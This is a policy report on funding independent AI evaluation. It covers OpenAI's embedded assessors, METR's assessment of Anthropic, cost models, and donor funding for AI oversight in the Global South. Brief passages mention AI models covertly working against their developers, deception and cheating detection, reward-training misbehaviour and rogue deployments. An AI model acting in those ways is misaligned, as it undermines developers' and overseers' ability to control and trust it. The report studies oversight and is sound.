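METR published its first results in November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

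Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Huo Jingnan reported in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the findings had also prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build more powerful AI.

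### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz set out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Apollo and Transluce published their own accounts. The fullest account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Team and length | Publication | Source |
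|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | – | – | Mowshowitz |
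| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December | One report; OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | Transluce |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | – | Some findings as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Mowshowitz |

The four groups have different financial relationships with OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and a workspace. METR does not charge for such work either, whereas Apollo generally asks for a market fee. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Its help may well make the models safer, but work done mainly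 for OpenAI's own researchers gives the public little independent scrutiny.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

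OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but insisted that it fell short of Altman's promise.

It is too early to judge the findings, but the assessors have arranged to record how the pilots go. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These records should be nearly as useful as the results to a funder deciding whether to pay for a second round, because they show how much an embedded assessor can see.

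### Singapore's pilot

In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation ran the pilot with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency that had set up the foundation. The testers examined finished applications, so they did not need access to a frontier developer's internal records. The organisers published their lessons in May and opened a continuing "sandbox" for similar work in July.

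The follow-up came quickly because a public agency had been involved from the start, so nobody had to persuade it afterwards. Participants in the pilot also had to accept less than METR asks of Anthropic. A firm that wants its chatbot to work has an obvious reason to let someone test it, so Singapore's success in recruiting volunteers is weak evidence that frontier developers would accept outsiders in their training teams.

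### What six people would cost for a year

Salaries are the largest cost of an embedded team. At Transluce's advertised salaries of $250,000 to $500,000, six people would earn between $1.5 million and $3 million a year in total. The table adds 25% of salaries for payroll taxes and benefits, and 20% for management, security and office costs. The computing figure equals Epoch AI's $600,000 grant. The amounts for legal work and outside review are assumptions.

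| Yearly cost | Pilot at one company | Permanent version at five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries of embedded staff | $1.5m–$3.0m | $7.5m–$15.0m |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $0.4m–$0.8m | $1.9m–$3.8m |
| Management, security and office | $0.3m–$0.6m | $1.5m–$3.0m |
| Computing | $0.6m | $3.0m |
| Legal work | $0.15m | $0.25m |
| Outside review | $0.2m | $0.5m |
| Central team of four to compare companies | – | $1.5m–$2.9m |
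| **Total** | **$3.1m–$5.3m** | **$16.1m–$28.4m** |

Free tokens from the developer would reduce the pilot's cost to between $2.5 million and $4.7 million. The permanent version costs slightly more than five times as much as the pilot, because the central team's cost outweighs the savings on legal and review work. A 0.1% levy on AI companies might raise $20 million a year, which is within the range of costs for the permanent version.

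Money may be easier to find than people. The permanent version needs 34 staff, which is comparable to METR's whole workforce.

Periodic visits would be far cheaper than a permanent presence. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's time. At the salaries and overheads in the table, the staff cost was perhaps $190,000 to $380,000. Two such visits a year to each of five companies would cost about $2 million to $4 million in staff time. METR (2025), which planned regular assessments of the whole industry, sought a broadly similar sum of about $5 million for the work in 2026.

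Visiting evaluators would miss things, however. The Hugging Face break-in lasted only several days, and a team that arrives twice a year would have to reconstruct such an incident from whatever records the company kept. A sensible pilot would therefore compare a permanent team at one company with periodic visits to another. The results would not be conclusive with so few companies, but they might show whether the permanent team found enough to justify several times the cost.

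### How pilots go wrong

Companies that volunteer for scrutiny are probably not typical. METR lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models since 2023. It produced 12 in partnership with Anthropic or OpenAI, and the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. A developer that expects an embarrassing report has the strongest reason to refuse, so a pilot with willing companies may make evaluation look easier, and the industry safer, than they are. Funders could at least publish the names of companies that declined.

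Companies that volunteer can also withdraw, or offer less the next time. METR's public list of its work from August to early November covers Anthropic and OpenAI, but includes nothing specifically about Google or Meta, which had both taken part in the first Frontier Risk Report. METR may have chosen to concentrate on two companies. Still, Kalkar and colleagues are right that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies. If a contract required three months' notice and let the evaluator publish the reason, a company could still withdraw, but it could not do so quietly.

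Important findings can stay private even when the evaluator controls its own report. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results. METR's warning about rogue deployments came from work on this kind of model. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to the managers whose work was assessed. But the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so a public regulator, or a second evaluator with the right to read the unredacted version, would be a more convincing check.

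A successful pilot may stop because nobody has agreed to pay for the next stage. Staff on twelve-month contracts will start looking for other jobs well before the end, and AI companies will be glad to hire them. By the time a government has read the final report and found the money to continue the work, the team may no longer exist.

Kalkar and colleagues raise the deeper objection that pilots can make bad terms normal. If evaluators get used to developers controlling access and redactions, legislators may copy those terms into law. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that evaluation on companies' terms entrenches a narrow purpose centred on the developers. This is a good argument for publishing every restriction, as Transluce intends to do, and for describing a pilot's terms as temporary. It is a weaker argument against running pilots, because terms can improve with practice. METR obtained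 better publication rights for its Frontier Risk Report than it had in some earlier agreements.

### Handing over to a government

Gujarat is the clearest example of a government taking over a trial that began with outside money. The regulator already ran a compulsory audit scheme, so it could adopt random assignment of auditors without a new law or agency.

New York City, by contrast, did not continue its pilot with public money. In 2007 it launched Opportunity NYC–Family Rewards, which paid poor families for meeting targets such as regular school attendance, medical check-ups and full-time work. The Rockefeller Foundation and other private donors financed the programme, and the research organisation MDRC evaluated it in a randomised trial of about 4,800 families. The payments reduced poverty while they lasted but had little effect on most children's schooling or on parents' employment.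 The city let the programme end in 2010, although a revised version later ran in the Bronx and Memphis.

The results explain part of the difference, since Gujarat's reforms greatly reduced false reports and New York's payments fell short on several of their main aims. The costs to the two governments also differed greatly. Gujarat's regulator could change the rules of an existing scheme and charge the plants, while New York would have had to fund a new benefit with public money every year. Two cases cannot prove which factor mattered more, but they suggest that a funder should look for a public body that already has a duty to fulfil, and for a source of money other than that body's own budget.

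New York's programme succeeded as a pilot. Donors paid to test an expensive idea, the evaluation found modest benefits, and taxpayers avoided a large permanent commitment. An AI pilot would succeed in a similar way if it showed that embedded assessors were no better than assessors who visit periodically, even if all the embedded assessors were then withdrawn.

Funders can also ask for the government's commitment before they spend anything. Andrew Carnegie did this with public libraries more than a century ago, when he generally required a town to provide a site and promise yearly support worth 10% of his gift before he paid for the building. A foundation could ask a state to promise to pay part of the second year's cost if the pilot meets its targets. A state that refuses even a conditional promise is unlikely to take over the funding later.

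The public requirement most similar to an AI pilot is Illinois's audit mandate, which starts in 2028. A twelve-month pilot that began in January 2027 would end just as the mandate takes effect. Its sponsors could invite the state to help choose the questions and the publication rule, so that officials would already know which terms had worked. Connecticut has gone further by starting its own pilot, in which evaluators chosen by the state will apply the state's risk standards.

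Gujarat took about five years to move from the trial to a statewide rule. The ordinary audits continued in the meantime, but an embedded team would break up without funding during such a gap. At the higher estimate of $5.3 million a year, about $16 million would pay for one-year pilots at three companies, or for a one-year pilot at one company and two more years of the team's work while a government prepares to take over. If no government has shown interest, funders would probably learn more from the three pilots. If a government has promised to take over a successful pilot, the money is better spent keeping a single team together until it does.

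## Who pays for AI governance capacity in the Global South?

In much of the Global South, the money for an audit pilot and any work that follows is more likely to come from a foreign aid agency or a foundation, whereas an American state that likes a pilot's results can pay to continue the work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in roughly a dozen institutions.

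They do not explain how they reached that range, and an estimate with published workings is far lower. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, which Coefficient Giving commissioned, puts aid and philanthropy for AI in poorer countries at about $302 million since 2017, or $33 million a year. Rethink Priorities started from *Funding AI for Good* (2025), in which Lin and colleagues examined 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements worth about $410 million. It then removed programmes for rich countries and counted half the money from programmes open to both rich and poor countries. Its researchers thought there was less than a 5% chance that the true figure was more than ten times higher or lower.

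Even the bottom of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's range is more than ten times Rethink Priorities' $33 million, so the two estimates probably measure different things. The $33 million figure is an average over nine years and leaves out calls that did not state a total. It is almost certainly too low for 2026, since a single British and Canadian programme now costs about half that much each year. But nobody can check the higher range without knowing what it includes.

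### Building, training, policy and testing

Both estimates count activities that have little to do with governance. In 2025, for example, an AI programme led by the United Arab Emirates texted 38 million Indian farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, according to The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026). Paying for those forecasts is deployment, teaching Indian researchers how such a model works is training, and helping a ministry write rules for it is policy. Testing would mean checking whether the forecasts were right, and for which farmers.

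Donor programmes most often fund deployment. Rethink Priorities found 25 programmes that made grants to organisations building or running AI tools, compared with five for training, five for research and evidence, and four for policy or standards. Some programmes appear in several categories, and the counts don't show how much money each category received. There was no separate category for testing systems already in use.

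Training can be cheap. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the full cost of a research fellow in Cape Town at about $20,500, of which 46% is the fellow's stipend. The fellowship had money for six people and room for up to nine more, so filling it would have taken about $185,000 more. On a much larger scale, the African Development Bank and Intel plan to teach general AI skills to three million people and 30,000 officials. Rethink Priorities doubts that such broad training for officials is useful, and the programme is unlikely to produce many people who can test a model.

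The clearest recent example of funding for testing is the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* reports that the alliance has more than CAD 5 million from Canada, Britain, Google.org and the philanthropy Community Jameel. According to the UK government, it is part of a $7.5 million collaboration with Google.org. The alliance will run experiments to find out which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. These experiments can show whether a chatbot raises farmers' incomes, but they may not reveal whether it also leaks their data. Even if donors spent the whole $7.5 million in one year, it would be about 2% of Galdon Clavell and Magaard's lower estimate.

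Governments in the Global South spend much more on AI than donors do but, like donors, they spend mainly on building it. India's national AI mission has a budget of about $1.25 billion. Brazil's AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent for oversight and governance. That is at most $21 million, or roughly $4 million a year.

### The main programmes

AI for Development (AI4D) is the programme most directly concerned with governance. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, and Sweden's aid agency started it in Africa in 2020 with CAD 20 million. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) joined later and now provides most of the money. According to FCDO's annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), the current phase is worth £63.6 million, including £53 million from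 Britain, and is due to end in March 2029.

By April 2025 AI4D was supporting 12 laboratories at public universities in 11 African countries, and policy hubs in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa. Its grantees had contributed to the national AI strategies of six African countries. The review gave AI4D an A+, mostly because it beat targets such as the number of events it supported (27 against a target of 10). Some of those targets were evidently too easy, and the review recommends more realistic ones. Two of the six goals concern policy and carry 46% of the weight in the score, but none concerns tests of AI systems that governments already use.

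Between 2022 and 2026, Germany's FAIR Forward, which the development agency GIZ runs, worked with the auditing group Eticas on 13 assessments of AI projects in Africa and Asia. The projects included landslide warnings in Rwanda and a tool for planning rural electricity in Uganda. The assessments were lighter than full audits, and GIZ and Eticas published the method for others to reuse.

Current AI is much larger. It launched at the Paris AI summit in 2025 with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, its grants so far and those of two American philanthropic initiatives have gone to policy research, advocacy, journalism, public education and community engagement. Current AI also works in rich countries, so only part of the $400 million should be counted as money for the Global South.

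The Gates Foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership in May 2026 for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. It combines grants with technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. The credits could pay for running a clinic's chatbot but not for people to test it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also worry that many services will come to rely on one company's model and face an uncertain future when the subsidy ends.

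The United Nations has proposals for funding AI capacity, but the money is less certain. In 2024 its member states asked the Secretary-General for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions, and a UN advisory body recommended a global fund. Because contributions would be voluntary, such a fund would have to seek money from many of the governments now cutting aid, or from companies and foundations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) divides what countries need into data, algorithms and computing power. A fund organised around those three needs would mainly help countries build AI, although evaluators could use the same data and computers.

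The AI safety funders described earlier have shown less interest in poorer countries. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals with the funder Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. It suggested that they could act as independent evaluators. Of its ten example countries, only Singapore is in the Global South as defined here, and Singapore is richer than most donor countries. A group in Brazil, India or Kenya could have applied, but it would first have had to argue that its country qualified.

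| Programme | Funders | Sum | Form of support | Recipients | End date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development | UK, Canada's IDRC | £63.6m | Project grants | Universities, policy institutes and developers, mainly in Africa and Asia | March 2029 | FCDO |
| FAIR Forward | Germany | – | Technical support and assessments | AI projects in Africa and Asia-Pacific | – | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
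| Current AI | Governments, foundations and companies | $400m at launch | Grants | Public-interest AI work in rich and poor countries | Five-year target set in 2025 | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| Gates–Anthropic partnership | Gates Foundation, Anthropic | $200m | Grants, usage credits, technical support | Health, education and economic programmes | – | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| UN financing for AI capacity | Voluntary contributors | – | Proposed fund | Developing countries | – | – |
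| Middle-powers call | Astralis, Macroscopic | About $10m | Grants, mostly $100,000 to $2m | Researchers, writers, builders and conveners | Applications closed October 2026 | Astralis Foundation |

### One grant, from London to Nairobi

The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a research institute in Nairobi, runs an AI4D laboratory that mentors African developers in responsible AI. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* lists the laboratory's grant as CAD 1,977,900 over 48 months, or about CAD 494,000 a year.

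The British share of AI4D's money goes first from FCDO to IDRC. In the year to March 2025, 86% of FCDO's budget for the programme was for research and dissemination, 4.9% for staff and travel, and 9.1% for indirect costs. The 86% included outside consultants, so grantees received somewhat less than that. Roughly 14% does not seem excessive for choosing and supervising 34 projects. ACTS then uses its grant to organise mentors for 13 developers and to offer scholarships to people with disabilities. The British money therefore passes through FCDO, IDRC and ACTS before it helps pay for this support.

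IDRC makes the first payment when everyone has signed the agreement. According to its *Managing funds*, it releases later payments only after it has approved the required work. Under its *Financial Reporting*, recipients submit a report of actual and forecast spending, in an approved format and signed by the project leader and the chief financial officer or a representative. An institute like ACTS can manage this, but a new evaluation group with three staff may not have a finance officer, or enough savings to pay salaries while it waits for approval.

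The grantee also carries the currency risk. ACTS forecasts its costs in its working currency, and IDRC converts each payment at the current exchange rate. But IDRC's *Grant Monitoring* caps what IDRC owes at the grant's amount in Canadian dollars. If ACTS budgets in Kenyan shillings and the shilling rises by 10% against the Canadian dollar, a year of work expected to cost CAD 494,000 will cost about CAD 544,000. The early payments will rise to match, and the grant will run out before the work is finished.

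According to IDRC's *Grants to Institutions Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the grantee normally absorbs a minor shortfall. It can ask for more money in exceptional cases, but only towards the end of the project, when it may already have cut staff. A funder that could hold reserves in several currencies would be better placed to bear this risk than a research institute in Nairobi.

IDRC also has to satisfy its own funder. Jointly funded projects needed financial approval from both FCDO and IDRC. AI4D's expansion into Asia avoids this by having each organisation pay the full cost of particular budget lines. By contrast, the Astralis call advertised an application that took less than an hour and a final decision within eight weeks. Private donors can more easily accept such a light process because they do not answer to a parliament.

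AI4D still funds local organisations more directly than much American aid did. The National reports that only 12% of funding from USAID, the American aid agency, went directly to local partners, partly because international contractors could handle its compliance rules. By contrast, University of Cape Town's *IDRC Call for Concept Notes* describes grants of CAD 1 million over three years that were open only to organisations registered in low- and middle-income African countries.

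### What the aid cuts have changed

The United States dismantled USAID in 2025. Early that year, AI4D's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* listed USAID as one of the programme's four core funders, but AI4D's current *About* page no longer does. USAID had agreed to help pay for a computing project, and Canada appears to have filled at least some of the gap. IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative* lists an active project of CAD 8.4 million over three years, and IDRC reports a further CAD 16 million from Canada for AI4D as a whole.

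Britain supplies 83% of AI4D's budget, so its cuts matter more. The government is reducing aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. Bond (2025), a network of British development charities, calculates that FCDO's programme budget will fall by a third, from £9.3 billion in 2024/25 to £6.19 billion in 2027/28. Civil Service World's *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts* reports that country and regional aid to Africa will fall by more than half, from £1.5 billion in 2024/25 to £677 million in 2028/29.

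AI4D has so far kept its £53 million commitment and its end date, which is better than Britain's other digital programmes have done. Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found no launch, procurement notice or budget line for four projects promised in the government's digital strategy. The only digital budget line he found in the published aid plans was £70 million over three years. AI4D could take roughly half of that, but FCDO has not said whether the programme is funded from this line.

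FCDO's commitment to AI4D may not last. Ministers' priorities in UK Parliament's *Official Development Assistance (ODA) programme allocations 2026/27* (2026) are humanitarian aid, health, and climate and nature, and ministers reserved the right to revise the plans. FCDO had about £46.5 million of its contribution left to pay in April 2025. If it cut that by a third, in line with its overall budget, AI4D would lose £15.5 million. IDRC would have to more than double its total contribution of £10.6 million to replace the lost money.

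Global aid fell by 23% in 2025, according to the *Annual report 2025-26* of ICAI, Britain's aid watchdog. Rethink Priorities estimates a chance of about 70% that aid for AI will decline over the next five to ten years. One of its interviewees, Markus Goldstein of the Center for Global Development, believes that AI now gets a disproportionate share of aid because it is the "new shiny thing". Technology companies may more than make up for the decline, but they have obvious reasons to prefer funding the deployment of AI to funding scrutiny of it.

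FCDO's review also warned that if donors put large sums into African languages and computing at once, they could overwhelm the few institutions able to manage the grants. IDRC was considering larger intermediaries to hold some of the funds. That might protect small institutes from receiving more than they can manage, but it would add another organisation between the donor and the work.

### What regional organisations ask for

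The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in September 2025. In *UCT launches African Hub to lead AI safety and governance debates* (University of Cape Town, 2025), Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI initiative, says the hub aims to bring Africa's priorities into global debates while building capacity and influencing policy. African governments asked for something more expensive in their 2025 declaration on AI, which announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and AI businesses.

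In 2024 CLIAS, a Latin American centre for AI and health, argued that the region needs a legal framework to ensure that medical AI is safe and of good quality. Language is another concern. Galdon Clavell and Magaard quote regional researchers as saying that "even when the AI speaks Spanish, it thinks in English". Institutions in 15 countries have responded by building their own model, Latam-GPT. An evaluator in the region would need tests written in local Spanish and Portuguese, because a model that passes a test in English can still misunderstand a patient in Lima.

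Stanford HAI (2024) reported that many Asian policymakers did not see computing power as a safe investment unless skilled people and good data came with it. Goldstein told Rethink Priorities that India's government had asked his organisation to help it evaluate which proposals for AI applications were most promising.

These accounts are not a neutral survey, because CLIAS and the Cape Town hub both receive money through IDRC, and organisations tend to describe needs that a funder might pay for. If few ask for auditors, the reason may only be that few donors have offered to fund any. Still, the emphasis on people, data and local rules suggests that a donor who pays only for computing power, or for credits on an American model, would be addressing a different need.

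### Should health and education come first?

ONE Campaign's *AI risks making global inequality worse* reports that about 605 million Africans, or 44% of the continent's population, have no electricity, so a health minister could reasonably ask why donors are paying for AI policy hubs at all. An article published by the Center for Global Development reports that vaccines supported by one advance purchase commitment had saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. By comparison, AI4D counted 1,100 people reached by its projects in its first year. The article's author directs the Market Shaping Accelerator, which has designed $10 billion to $12 billion of similar schemes, and hopes that AI wealth will pay for them.

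That comparison is a little unfair, because AI4D was new and the beneficiaries of a better AI law are hard to count. Britain's £53 million for AI4D is only about 4% of the £1.25 billion it has pledged to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, but that sum would still vaccinate a great many children. AI4D's supporters therefore have to show that the money does some good that vaccines cannot.

Funders can most easily defend spending on tests of AI that public services already use. In Brazil, a system that warns hospital staff when patients are likely to deteriorate had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. If such a system misses sick patients, paying to find the fault is a form of health spending. General AI courses are harder to defend this way, as is computing power in places where clinics have no reliable electricity.

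Much of the conflict would disappear if health and education funders paid for testing from the budgets of the AI tools they support. One per cent of the Gates–Anthropic partnership would be $2 million, more than ACTS will receive in four years.

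## Why do funded projects in the Global South rarely leave lasting evaluation capacity?

A health funder can pay to have its AI tools tested, but when the contract ends the ministry may still have nobody who can test the next version. Two papers from 2026 explain this differently. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue that African researchers often help to design evaluations without controlling the computers, models and money needed to run them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard think that evaluators mainly lack customers, and that skilled people will appear once somebody pays for their work regularly. A funder who thinks the main problem is lack of control should give institutions long-term money, while one who thinks it is lack of customers should write evaluation into its grant agreements.

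### Designing a test and running it

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for evaluations of AI in African settings between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their disagreements by discussion.

Adan and colleagues coded the 12 projects for two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test depends on. The table groups the projects by these codes.

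| Control of design | Control of infrastructure | Projects | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-led | African-led | Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study; SAfriSenti, a South African study of sentiment in tweets | High |
| African-led | Partial | Lelapa AI's InkubaLM language model | Partial |
| African-led | External | AfroBench, IrokoBench and Uhura, three language benchmarks | Partial |
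| African-led | None used | A critique of a medical benchmark; a review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |
| Partial | External | Kenya's part in joint tests of AI agents | Minimal |
| External | External | Kenya's part in multilingual joint tests; two medical studies led from Spain and the United States | None, or not assessed |

Africans led the design of eight projects, but only two of these also controlled their own infrastructure. Projects that had only design authority were at most partly independent.

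That result is weaker than it sounds because, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge, their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence. Their codebook describes partial independence as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, so a project on borrowed infrastructure could hardly have scored higher.

Their treatment of funding is also debatable. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource because the funder cannot take it back at will during the funded period. So a grantee that avoids annoying a funder before the next renewal would still score as highly independent. They say they code companies' credits as partial control, but they coded the three credit-funded benchmarks as external control and only Lelapa as partial. This does not affect the main result, since all four scored partial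 independence anyway.

Adan and colleagues found that all 12 projects they studied ran on grants, credits or agreements with an end date. No project was documented as having dedicated computing power, a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years all at once. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented every condition in AEF-1, the minimum standard that Transluce helped to create, although Adan and colleagues concede that few academic evaluations anywhere would. They used only public documents, so they would have missed a ministry that tests its own systems without publicising it. The proportions also mean little, since there were only 12 projects and they were chosen partly for being well documented.

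The missing resource is sometimes staff rather than hardware. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients to one of the medical studies, and ten African co-authors received credit for collecting images. Researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single standard graphics card. A donor could have bought each hospital the same card, but that would not have provided the staff to use it.

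### Sunbird AI and AfroBench

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan nonprofit, is the study's best example of an evaluator that controls its own work. Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Whisper, OpenAI's automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, on between one and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda for *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, and tested each version on the same 1,000 recordings. The word error rate fell to 12.5% with 50 hours of training data and to 7.1% with the full dataset. In a separate test on Kikuyu, noisy or unclear reference transcripts accounted for 39% of the worst results, so paying for careful transcription may be more useful than buying more chips.

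The computing for the whole experiment was cheap, at about $340 if a GPU-hour (one hour's use of one AI chip) is assumed to cost $3. This is based on the times that Akera and colleagues list for Kinyarwanda, which add up to about 86 hours of training and 27 of evaluation. Adan and colleagues put the computing at about 20 GPU-hours, but that matches only the longest training run.

Sunbird's staff cost far more than that, and the Hewlett Foundation was helping to pay for them. The foundation's *Sunbird AI* (2021) records $750,000 in general operating support over three years, which it later renewed. Its *Sunbird AI* (2022) records another $40,000 for business planning. Adan and colleagues say a Hewlett grant also paid for the chips, though Akera and colleagues do not mention Hewlett in their acknowledgements.

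The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a grant of $249,400 over 18 months to the university, also in Kampala, for a speech-recognition benchmark and guidelines. That is about $166,000 a year, a similar scale to Hewlett's $250,000. But the Gates grant pays for a dataset and a document, and the university must find other money to pay whoever maintains them. Sunbird published its Kinyarwanda study more than four years after Hewlett's 2021 grant began. An 18-month grant begun at the same time would have ended almost three years before the study came out.

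Sunbird, however, was testing models it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team worked with models it had adapted. No company could refuse either team access or object to its findings. The two most independent projects therefore provide little evidence about whether an African evaluator with its own money could scrutinise somebody else's system.

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 language models, including some from OpenAI and Google, on 15 kinds of task across 64 African languages, and found that the models did much worse in those languages than in English. OpenAI and Google supplied usage credits. Microsoft and Canadian public funders also supported the work.

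Ojo and colleagues report that testing cost roughly $2,500 each for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, plus $1,200 for a service that runs open models. They write that such costs limited which models they could test, and they made a smaller version of the benchmark, with seven datasets and 14 African languages, so that adding a new model would cost less. The three bills total $6,200, or about 2.5% of what Hewlett was giving Sunbird each year, so a foundation could easily have paid for what the companies' credits covered.

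AfroBench also shows how hard it can be to say where evaluation capacity is located. Adan and colleagues code it as African-led because of the role of Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, although several of the benchmark's authors, including the first and last, list Canadian institutions alongside their African affiliations. The benchmark is valuable wherever its authors live, but a funder that wants a team in Lagos or Nairobi should ask where the team's members will work after the grant ends.

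### Kenya and international joint testing

Governments have tried to share evaluation work through an international network of ten AI institutes, which has published three joint testing exercises. Kenya is the only African member. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore's institute generated answers in Kiswahili on its own platform, and Kenyan staff checked and analysed them.

Kenya did more in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, with simulated tools for the agents to use. The exercise had 79 fraud tasks in all. Singapore again ran the main tests, while France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise.

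Two AI models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human reviewers checked their verdicts. The models' verdicts differed from the reviewers' in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model, and in most risk categories they differed most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the judging models supports only English, according to its developer. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice bad scoring in Kiswahili, but there is no public evidence that they could replace the judging model and rerun the tests.

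Canada's position was similar to Kenya's. It translated and annotated tests in Farsi and Cantonese and wrote the analyses, but it has no recorded model runs either. Canada can afford to rent computers, so absence from the list of countries that ran models does not prove that a country was too poor or that the leaders excluded it. Kenya and Canada may both have agreed to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues say that documents cannot settle this, and they plan to interview the participants.

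Countries may differ in what they can do outside the exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names several Australian organisations whose researchers contributed, including the Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The exercise gave these groups practice they can use in other work. Similarly, a funder could pay a university or company in Nairobi to run the Kiswahili tests.

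It might have to wait for the opportunity, because Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance for outside evaluators and plans for more guidance on agents, but mentions no new round of tests.

### Fewer than twenty audits in ten years

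Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted how often anyone other than a system's developer has examined AI that is already in use. They found fewer than 20 published audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

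The total depends on what one includes. The list contains two unreleased audits, and it would pass 20 if each of the dozen or more case summaries from GobLab, a Chilean university group, were counted separately, though even 40 would be a small number.

Access to government systems was an obstacle, as well as money. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. In Buenos Aires, examiners gained access to the city's facial-recognition system through a court order in 2022. The law restricted searches to people on a list of fugitives, but the examiners found that users had searched for more than 15,000 others.

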